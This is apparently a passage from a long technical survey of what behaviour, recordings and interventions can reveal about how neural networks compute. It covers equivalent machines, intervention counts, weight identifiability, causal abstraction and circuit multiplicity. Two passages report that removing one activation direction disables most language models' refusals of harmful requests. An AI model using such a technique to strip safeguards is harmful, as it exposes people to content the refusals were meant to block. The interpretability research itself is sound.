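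Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, define the relation for trained models. Let β(θ) be the predictive behaviour of a model with internal configuration θ, meaning its distribution of outputs for each input. Then

$$\theta\sim\theta' \iff \beta(\theta)=\beta(\theta').$$

Configurations related in this way have the same error on the training data and the same expected error on new data, so neither training error nor a benchmark score can distinguish between them. The one a network ends up with depends on other things, such as its starting weights and the training method.

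The idea goes back at least to 1956, when the mathematician Edward Moore published thought experiments on sequential machines. Moore's experimenter sends signals into a machine with finitely many internal states and observes its output. A machine that reports whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s needs only two states. Another machine could use four states to count the 1s modulo 4 and then report whether the count is odd, and no sequence of signals could distinguish it from the first.

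Moore proved that if every state of a machine can be reached from every other, there is a smallest machine of this kind with the same behaviour, and it is unique except for the names of its states. We can find it by merging states that no experiment can distinguish, such as the states for counts of 0 and 2 in the four-state machine. But the actual machine may be larger. Moore also showed that a finite experiment can't rule out every machine with different behaviour unless the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states. A large enough machine could output odd and even correctly for a thousand signals and then fail.

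### A recurrent network and its feed-forward twin

In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (November 2026), He, Wu and colleagues built two small networks that behave identically in a test but differ in their internal structure. One is recurrent, so its units affect one another in loops over time, while the other is feed-forward, so influence runs through it in only one direction.

The recurrent network has four units, each either on or off. At every update, each unit should switch on if an odd number of the other three are on. The units follow this rule with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The feed-forward network is a chain in which the first unit is a fair coin and each later unit copies the one before it with probability 0.697. The tester sets unit 1 and reads the output two updates later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain.

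In both networks, the output matches the input with probability 0.578. The starting values of the other three units in the recurrent network don't matter, because each affects the output by two routes that cancel. That leaves the input and the product of the four units' fidelities, 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155. The two links in the chain each have a fidelity of 0.394, and the product of those two fidelities is also 0.155.

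He and colleagues compare the networks by their integrated information, which one theory identifies with consciousness. Roughly, it measures how much of a system's influence over its own past and future states would be lost by cutting the system in the least damaging way. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has zero. Tests that set the input and read the output two updates later provide no evidence about which network is present, however many are run.

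Recording one internal unit changes this. If the tester also reads unit 2 after the first update, the expected evidence for the recurrent network reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong a tenth of the time. If the tester reads all four units, it reaches those odds after about four trials.

The networks match only at a delay of two updates. After one update, the probability of a given output can differ by as much as 0.48, and after three by 0.07, so a tester who varied the delay could tell this pair apart without looking inside. But He and colleagues prove that for any recurrent network of this kind and any chosen delay, some feed-forward network has the same input–output behaviour and no integrated information. The construction copies the units for each moment in time, so four units followed for two updates become twelve. Philosophers and neuroscientists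 have used this "unfolding" to argue that no experiment can test theories that tie consciousness to causal structure. He and colleagues reply that unfolding rules out only tests of behaviour, since recordings or interventions inside the network can distinguish the recurrent version from the feed-forward one.

Incomplete recordings can leave a similar ambiguity. In one version of the four-unit network, a recording of three units over a single update is consistent with integrated information anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits, out of a maximum of 1.21 for a four-unit system. In a related five-unit network with two hidden units, the recordings depend only on the product of the hidden units' fidelities, so fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 give the same recordings as 0.50 and 0.64, however long the tester watches. The tester can distinguish the two cases by setting one hidden unit once and reading the next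 update.

### How many interventions a claim requires

He and colleagues turn these examples into a general rule for claims about a mechanism, such as "this network's integrated information exceeds half a bit". Let D* be the amount of evidence that an average trial provides against the hardest alternative to rule out, among all mechanisms that would make the claim false. The tester divides the trials between the available experiments in the way that makes this amount as large as possible. If a test must wrongly accept the claim with probability at most α, and is sure to accept it when the true mechanism is the one under study, the average number of trials it needs is at least

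$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}.$$

If D* is zero, as it is for the recurrent network and its twin, the test can't accept the claim with probability greater than α, even when the claim is true. If D* is positive, a tester who starts without knowing the mechanism can approach the lower limit as α becomes very small, but needs more at ordinary error levels. In one simulation with α at about 5 per cent, the adaptive method needed 4.65 times the lower limit.

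The rule also applies to claims about circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out a task. He and colleagues study attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. In an interchange intervention, they replace the outputs of some heads with those the same heads produce on another prompt. The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers the other prompt's answer. A typical claim is that intervening on some set of at most three heads succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time.

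For such a claim, the cost depends on how far the best set is above the threshold. With an error level of 5 per cent, the formula gives:

| Success rate of the best set | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|
| 94% | 293 |
| 92% | 1,264 |
| 91% | 5,229 |

Halving the distance to the threshold means the test needs about four times as many prompts, so an estimate from a small batch can mislead. When He and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 prompts, they 38 per cent of the time accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16 per cent of the time.

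They then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot study. Before the audit began, they recorded the claims and the number of interventions they expected each to need. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80 per cent range for 89 per cent of the confirmed claims. He and colleagues registered only claims that the pilot had already supported, so the high success rate does not mean that published claims about circuits are usually right. The results do show that a pilot can be used to predict how many interventions are needed to check a claim properly.

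The same method can test a safety mechanism. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, He and colleagues confirmed that removing a single direction from the model's internal activations stops it from refusing more than 90 per cent of them. Each confirmation took 120 to 200 interventions. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 65 to 91 per cent before. Counting refusals alone could not have shown that they depended on one direction.

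Networks with similar accuracy often had circuits of different sizes. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s, and all of them were always right. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the smallest sufficient set had two hidden units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. He et al. also examined ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m, which differed only in their random seeds. The runs completed sentences with the right one of two names 91 to 99 per cent of the time. One head was enough in two runs, while four needed two heads and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest set the search found had five.

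These comparisons are weaker evidence than the constructed pair about the limits of what behaviour can reveal about internal structure. Networks with equal accuracy can assign different probabilities to the same answers, or behave differently on other inputs, so a more thorough test of their outputs might distinguish them.

### When the function determines the weights

For some kinds of network, the inputs and outputs reveal almost everything. Suppose a tester knows that a network consists of layers of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In many cases, the tester can then work out all the weights from the network's function, apart from two kinds of change that never affect it:

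- *Permutation* changes the order of the neurons in a layer.
- *Rescaling* multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, 3 · max(0, 2x) equals 6 · max(0, x).

Neither change meaningfully alters the causal structure. Permutation only renames the neurons, and rescaling is like recording a temperature in different units. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that permutation preserves the network's outputs for every kind of neuron, but rescaling does not for some, including those that use the S-shaped function tanh. With tanh, reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and all its weights preserves the outputs, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t).

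To see how a function can reveal a network's internal order, consider

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max\bigl(0,\ \max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)-1\bigr).$$

The graph of this function consists of flat pieces that meet along creases, where a neuron switches on or off. The two neurons in the first layer switch at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, so their creases are straight. The second-layer neuron's crease runs along x₂ = 1 while x₁ is negative, turns diagonally at (0, 1), and turns again at (1, 0) to follow x₁ = 1. It bends where it meets the first two neurons' creases. A network with one hidden layer can produce only straight creases, so the bends show that another neuron receives the outputs of the first two. The tester can discover all this by varying the inputs and watching the output.

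In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) use this geometry to prove that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have a width of at least two has a region of possible weights in which the network's function determines the weights up to permutation and rescaling. Earlier proofs covered only some of these architectures, such as those with hidden layers at least as wide as the input.

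"Most" in the title refers to architectures, not weights. The theorem guarantees that the region exists, but a trained network may lie outside it. Grillo and Montúfar also construct a region in which the weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no smaller network of the same depth could compute that function. Removing unnecessary neurons therefore does not always make the weights unique.

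The results are stronger for tanh. According to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019), Charles Fefferman proved that the function determines a tanh network, up to obvious changes, if the network meets conditions that exclude special cases. Vlačić and Bölcskei removed the need for those conditions in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (2020) by describing every feed-forward tanh network that computes a given function. Their result covers networks with different architectures, so the tester doesn't have to know how many layers the network has or how they connect.

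The newest theorems concern neurons that apply a polynomial. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, settled the identifiability question for certain networks without biases, in which the polynomial has a high degree and is not one of a few exceptions. Their result covers networks with one hidden layer and deeper networks in which the degree grows from layer to layer. In October 2026, *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* extended it to deep networks that use a single polynomial throughout.

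In these networks, the function determines the weights up to permutation exactly when no neuron is inactive or redundant. A neuron is inactive if its incoming weights or its outgoing weights are all zero. Two neurons in the same layer are redundant if they have the same non-zero incoming weights. For example, if the outgoing weights of two such neurons are 1 and 2, changing them to 0.5 and 2.5 leaves the function unchanged, because only their sum affects the output.

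### When the architecture is unknown

These theorems don't contradict the bit-flip example, because they cover a much smaller set of possible mechanisms. If the tester knew that the bit passed through exactly three links with equal error rates, a wrong output in 24.4 per cent of runs would imply that each link flips the bit with probability 0.1. Without that knowledge, the same figure also fits a single link with an error rate of 24.4 per cent. Assuming a particular kind of network narrows the possibilities, just as assuming linear relations with non-Gaussian noise does when choosing between X → Y and Y → X.

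For ReLU networks, the function doesn't even determine the number of layers. Since max(0, max(0, x)) equals max(0, x), one can insert a layer that simply copies the previous one. Vlačić and Bölcskei give another example with a clipped ReLU, written ρ(t), which equals t between 0 and 1, stays at 0 below that range and stays at 1 above it. For every t,

$$\rho(t)=\tfrac12\rho(2t)+\tfrac12\rho(2t-1).$$

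We can therefore replace one neuron with two, then replace one of those with two, and so on. This gives infinitely many networks of different sizes that compute the same function.

The tanh result shows that an unknown architecture is not always an obstacle, but the tester must still know that the network is feed-forward and uses tanh. Suppose one device passes a signal through the same layer twice, and another passes it through two separate layers with identical weights. Both compute the same function and can be written as the same feed-forward network. But damaging the layer in the first device affects both steps, while damaging one layer in the second affects only one step. We therefore can't infer from the function how the physical parts are arranged.

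The theorems also assume that the tester knows the function's exact value for every possible input. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that more networks will fit if the tester knows only its values on a finite sample. A language model's prompts also consist of discrete tokens, so a tester with only a text interface can't vary an input smoothly to find where a crease bends. For prompts up to a fixed length, a large enough lookup table could reproduce all the model's output distributions exactly.

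Results for language model architectures are also much less complete. Kohn and colleagues report that the question is settled for certain attention networks with a single head, but the models that He and colleagues audited have hundreds of heads. Grillo and Montúfar say that work on classifying the symmetries of transformers, the usual architecture for language models, has only recently started.

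A developer who has the weights doesn't need to recover them from the function the network computes. But even when all the weights are known, there may be more than one explanation of how the network carries out a task.

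## What recordings and interventions inside a network leave open

In the bit-flip system X → M₁ → M₂ → Y, recording M₁ and M₂ revealed their order because X affected M₂ only through M₁. If X affects both directly, recordings no longer show which one affects the other.

Suppose a tester sets X to 0 or 1. M₁ copies X with probability 0.9. M₂ equals X whenever M₁ does, and otherwise a fair coin sets M₂. Both variables then match X in 90 per cent of runs, only M₂ matches in 5 per cent, and neither matches in the remaining 5 per cent. The same records would arise if M₂ came first and copied X with probability 0.95, while M₁ differed from X whenever M₂ did and in one out of 19 of the runs where M₂ matched X.

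All three variables are adjacent, so there is no v-structure. The tester knows that the arrows at X point away from it, but Meek's rules can't direct the line between M₁ and M₂. The tester can find its direction by setting M₁ to the opposite of X. M₂ will then match X in half of the runs if M₁ causes M₂, and in 95 per cent if M₂ causes M₁. Knowing that the device computes M₁ before M₂ would settle the direction without an experiment.

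### Why the theory fits most networks poorly

The developer of an ordinary neural network already knows the order of computation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the activations of layer l as

$$a^{(l)}=f^{(l)}\bigl(a^{(l-1)}\bigr),$$

where a⁽⁰⁾ is the input and each function f is fixed once training ends. The code and weights show which units feed into which, so there are no undirected edges between units to resolve.

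The equation also has no noise term, so the input determines every activation, and this makes faithfulness fail. Suppose M₁ copies X exactly and M₂ copies M₁ exactly. The true graph is the chain X → M₁ → M₂. But knowing any one of the three variables fixes the other two, so every pair is independent given the third. The method that joins two variables only when no set separates them would draw no edges, even though the three variables are equal in every run.

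Language models usually sample their output tokens at random, but this randomness enters after the last layer, and each sampled token then becomes part of the next input. Unlike the randomness in the bit-flip system, it doesn't add noise to the links between internal units.

### An equivalence class from attention weights

Researchers can still use a network's activations to build an equivalence class over other variables. In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) treat the tokens of a single input as the variables and infer a PAG over them.

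An attention layer computes a list of numbers, called values, for each token. Its output for a token is a weighted average of the values of all the tokens. The weights form a matrix A with one row per token, and each row sums to one. If the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the outputs have the covariance matrix

$$C=AA^{\top}.$$

The covariance matrix of a linear Gaussian causal model has the same form, with a matrix of the total effects of each variable's disturbance on every variable in place of A. Rohekar and colleagues therefore treat C as the covariance matrix of a causal model and use partial correlations calculated from it to test for conditional independence.

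For example, suppose three tokens have the attention matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.25&0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The outputs for tokens 1 and 2 then have a correlation of 0.71, those for tokens 2 and 3 have 0.58, and those for tokens 1 and 3 have 0.41. Since 0.71 × 0.58 is 0.41, the outputs for tokens 1 and 3 are independent given the output for token 2. The method therefore finds no direct link between tokens 1 and 3, even though token 3 gives equal weight to tokens 1 and 2. The PAG is 1 ∘—∘ 2 ∘—∘ 3, which leaves both causal directions open.

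Rohekar and colleagues apply the method to the weights from the deepest attention layer to explain sentiment classifications and recommendations. They prove that the true graph belongs to the inferred class under demanding conditions. Each sequence must come from its own causal model, the network must represent each token uniquely in its output, and the Markov condition and faithfulness must hold. Errors in the network's predictions can also lead to errors in the graph.

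The assumption that values are uncorrelated is also doubtful. Rohekar and colleagues justify it by the central limit theorem, but that theorem describes the shape of a sum's distribution and doesn't imply that two sums are uncorrelated. Tokens that the network represents similarly will generally have correlated values. Even if every assumption holds, the graph describes the process that generated the sequence, not the algorithm the network runs.

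### What interchange interventions test

Someone with full access to a network can set any unit to any value and observe the effect on all later units. That settles how the units affect one another, but not which simpler algorithm they carry out together.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task on four bits, A₁ to A₄. The answer is 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 if only one pair matches. One obvious algorithm has three steps:

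1. Set B₁ to 1 if A₁ equals A₂, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if A₃ equals A₄, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Output 1 if B₁ equals B₂, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a network has two hidden units that compute max(0, A₁ − A₂) and max(0, A₂ − A₁). Both are zero exactly when A₁ = A₂, so together they can represent B₁. Two similar units can represent B₂.

An interchange intervention tests this proposal. On the input 1100 both pairs match, so the output is 1. On the input 1000 the first pair doesn't match, and the two units for B₁ have the values 1 and 0. We run the network on 1100 but replace those two units' values with the ones they had on 1000. If we set B₁ to 0 in the algorithm and leave B₂ at 1, it outputs 0, so the network should too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the two outputs agree. If they agree for every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction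 of the network under the proposed map.

The result depends on which maps we allow. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the same task. Its variable D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and its variable D₂ holds the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can infer this because the second pair matches exactly when D₁ equals D₂. Every state of the circuit therefore translates into a state of the three-step algorithm.

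Whether this circuit runs the three-step algorithm depends on which maps and interventions we decide should count. If we may set only one variable at a time, it doesn't, because setting D₁ never changes the output, whereas setting B₁ can. But we might also allow an intervention that gives D₂ a new mechanism, so that it becomes 1 exactly when the second pair doesn't match. That has the same effect as setting B₁ to 0. Further experiments can't settle the question, because we already know how the circuit responds to every change.

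This ambiguity differs from Markov equivalence because the candidate algorithms for a network may have different variables, in which case no single essential graph can summarise them all.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how many explanations can fit one network. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output to compute "exclusive or" (XOR). XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

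Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning logic gates to its neurons to fit their activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for sets of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found perfect mappings for both algorithms, 159 in all, not counting those that another mapping already covered.

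In further experiments, Méloux and colleagues varied the size of the network and trained it on other logic gates:

| Width of hidden layers | Median number of circuit interpretations | Median number of perfect mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had fewer neurons to spare for each gate. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, but did not change significantly after that.

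Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two explanations, and they can count a circuit with an unnecessary neuron separately from the circuit without it, which raises these numbers. But their searches were incomplete. They didn't consider gates spread over several neurons when interpreting circuits, and they left out the largest circuits in the further experiments.

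The networks were also tiny. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. They acknowledge that language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

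### Choosing the smallest circuit

An obvious way to reduce the number of explanations is to prefer small circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four standards of smallness. Its example is a network with two input bits and six components, whose output is the XOR of all six components.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
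| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ xor x₂ |
| v₆ | 0 |

The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of its components is also x₂. (This sense of "faithful" is unrelated to the faithfulness assumption about independences.)

| Standard, from weakest to strictest | Circuit that meets it |
|---|---|
| Removing at least one of its components would break the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
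| Removing any single component would break it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Removing any group of components would break it | v₂, v₄ |
| No smaller circuit is faithful | v₁ |

Under the third standard, five circuits qualify: v₁ alone, and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Only the strictest standard gives a unique answer, and that uniqueness depends on the example. Adding two more components that each compute x₂ would leave the network's output unchanged, but three circuits would then tie for the smallest.

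The unique smallest circuit also omits components that the output depends on. It contains only v₁, which would be enough on its own, but removing any one of the first five components from the full network changes the output.

Hadad and colleagues use the four standards to search for circuits that provably match a network across a continuous range of inputs. In their tests on image classifiers, circuits chosen by checking only sampled inputs could fail after tiny changes to an image. Their method rules out such circuits, but several different circuits may still pass.

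### Maps that fit any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues looked for variables in individual neurons or groups of neurons. But a network may spread a variable over a whole layer, so researchers often apply a map to the layer's activations before looking for it. A linear map, for example, can rotate the space of activations so that a variable lies along a single axis. Researchers then replace the value on that axis with the value from another input, reverse the rotation and let the network finish computing.

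Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that, under five conditions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for interventions that use values produced by real inputs:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
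- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer lead to that output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so the map can identify the input from the pattern and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, the map must convert the altered variables back into activations that lead to the algorithm's output, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The map therefore performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

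Sutter and colleagues also tested maps that they could train in practice. One task was to supply the name that completes a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Their proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They tried to align it with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters.

With a powerful non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent in untrained models with random weights. In another experiment, it exceeded 80 per cent in a small network with random weights, on a version of the pair-matching task that used vectors instead of bits. Neither result follows from the theorem, because these networks couldn't solve the tasks. A high score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned an algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

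Linear maps gave more plausible results. In the largest Pythia model, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, while the most powerful map scored almost perfectly throughout. But a network may not store its variables linearly, in which case a linear map may miss them. Allowing unrestricted maps makes it possible to find variables that the network doesn't represent. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

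### Restricting the map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They see it as a stronger version of an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, a physical system implements almost any computation. They would call an algorithm "implemented" even if the map is strange, because we can still use the map to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. They think a good explanation should predict behaviour on inputs that were not used to find the map.

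For example, suppose a child can do the pair-matching task with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work for up and down arrows, provided the child can tell them apart. If the child can tell them apart but still fails the task, the three-step algorithm at best describes a narrower skill.

One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this standard. The maps for the sentence task had low accuracy on names that were not in their training data, apparently because they had memorised facts about particular names. But they worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the result of such a test depends on how different the new inputs are from the training data.

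In the vector experiment, Sutter and colleagues found accurate maps without much trouble for every algorithm except one, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step. Accuracy for that algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the maps guaranteed by the theorem are hard to find in practice, since even multi-layered networks couldn't learn them, but the networks failed only on this one algorithm.

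Restricting the map to linear functions assumes that the network stores information linearly, and the conclusion can be wrong if it doesn't. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear form. They knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained language model, which is some evidence for linear maps but doesn't rule out exceptions.

### When different circuits share a mechanism

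The large number of circuits may also exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. After "A B C D", some other tokens and then "A B C", the model should output "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency, added a mixed condition, and ran the circuit search three times with different data for each condition and model.

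The circuits overlapped surprisingly little. The table gives the connections that two circuits share as a percentage of those that appear in either.

| Model | Two searches in the same band | Searches in different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| Pythia-410m | 44.6 | 43.0 |
| Pythia-1b | 47.8 | 46.5 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 38.5 | 36.6 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the small but consistent difference between the two columns means that models process rare and common tokens differently. They started from the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as in the condition they came from. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions alone recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

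To check whether these tests could have missed a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to either copy an answer from the prompt or use a memorised one, depending on a cue in the prompt. In these networks, the same tests did detect two mechanisms. The tests on Pythia could still have missed very small effects, or differences between token positions or within a single component.

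Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search draws from an equivalence class of circuits that perform the same function. This class is defined by function, not by conditional independences. Two researchers who find different circuits in the same model may therefore have found parts of the same mechanism, although this result alone doesn't identify the algorithm that mechanism carries out.

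*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether two networks run the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. Two interpretations count as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, then check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer and 1 if they are closer half the time.

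Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. Networks that used the same algorithm scored high. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries, and the average score between these two groups was 0.01. The average among the sorting algorithms was 0.43, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

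On the sentence-completion task, the average similarity score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. But Sun and Toneva used the circuits from those studies to decide which components they could change, so the agreement isn't fully independent evidence. They also measured similarity with linear maps, so they relied on much the same assumption as the linear searches for an algorithm.

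### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction or control. Physicists, for instance, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who wants to stop a model from refusing requests can remove the direction He and colleagues studied, without knowing the whole algorithm behind refusal.

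This reply is convincing when the intended use is close to what people have tested, but weaker when two explanations predict different results for a change that matters. In the pair-matching task, both circuits give the right answer to every input. But damaging B₁ can change the output of a circuit that runs the three-step algorithm directly, while damaging D₁ never changes the output of the other circuit. A developer who only needs correct answers can use either description, but one who plans to edit or prune the circuit needs to know which description fits it.

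Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about success on a benchmark, which doesn't by itself show when a method will work elsewhere. They ask researchers to state three things: the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the hypotheses that their evidence can't tell apart. Their example is refusal:

| Evidence | Supported claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
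|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | We can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes the refusal rate | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, and it will handle new jailbreaks |
| A changed activation would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt | The change would have worked in this case | The change will work on other prompts |

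Joshi and colleagues describe claims of the third kind as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about a specific change to a network's activations. A tester can run the same prompt again, changing only those activations, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient again from the same starting point. Verification is harder when the claim covers changes that nobody has tried.

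### Stating the assumptions

In another position paper, *Position* (2026), Lin and Liu ask researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. They argue that papers often report a good score, such as high interchange intervention accuracy, as if it established the mechanism. The perfect scores on untrained Pythia models show why this can be a mistake.

In a review of ten well-known papers on the inner workings of networks, none had a section on the assumptions needed to identify a mechanism. Six discussed those assumptions in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Five treated a performance measure as evidence for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify doing so, and three more did this in part.

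They then had two people classify another 30 papers. Between 19 and 26 relied on performance measures in this way, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. None appeared to have a section on assumptions, but the two people saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, so this is weak evidence about the full papers.

Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately, and one person classified them. In the larger sample, agreement between the coders was modest. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it relied on a performance measure instead. The audit shows that the practice exists in prominent work, but not how common it is.

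Lin and Liu want papers to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, how the evidence is supposed to identify the mechanism. The main text should list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. A claim about a circuit that picks the right name in a sentence would rest on three assumptions: the circuit includes every pathway that matters, swapping activations doesn't switch on normally inactive pathways, and the chosen score measures the behaviour in question. Lin and Liu would have the researchers test the first two.
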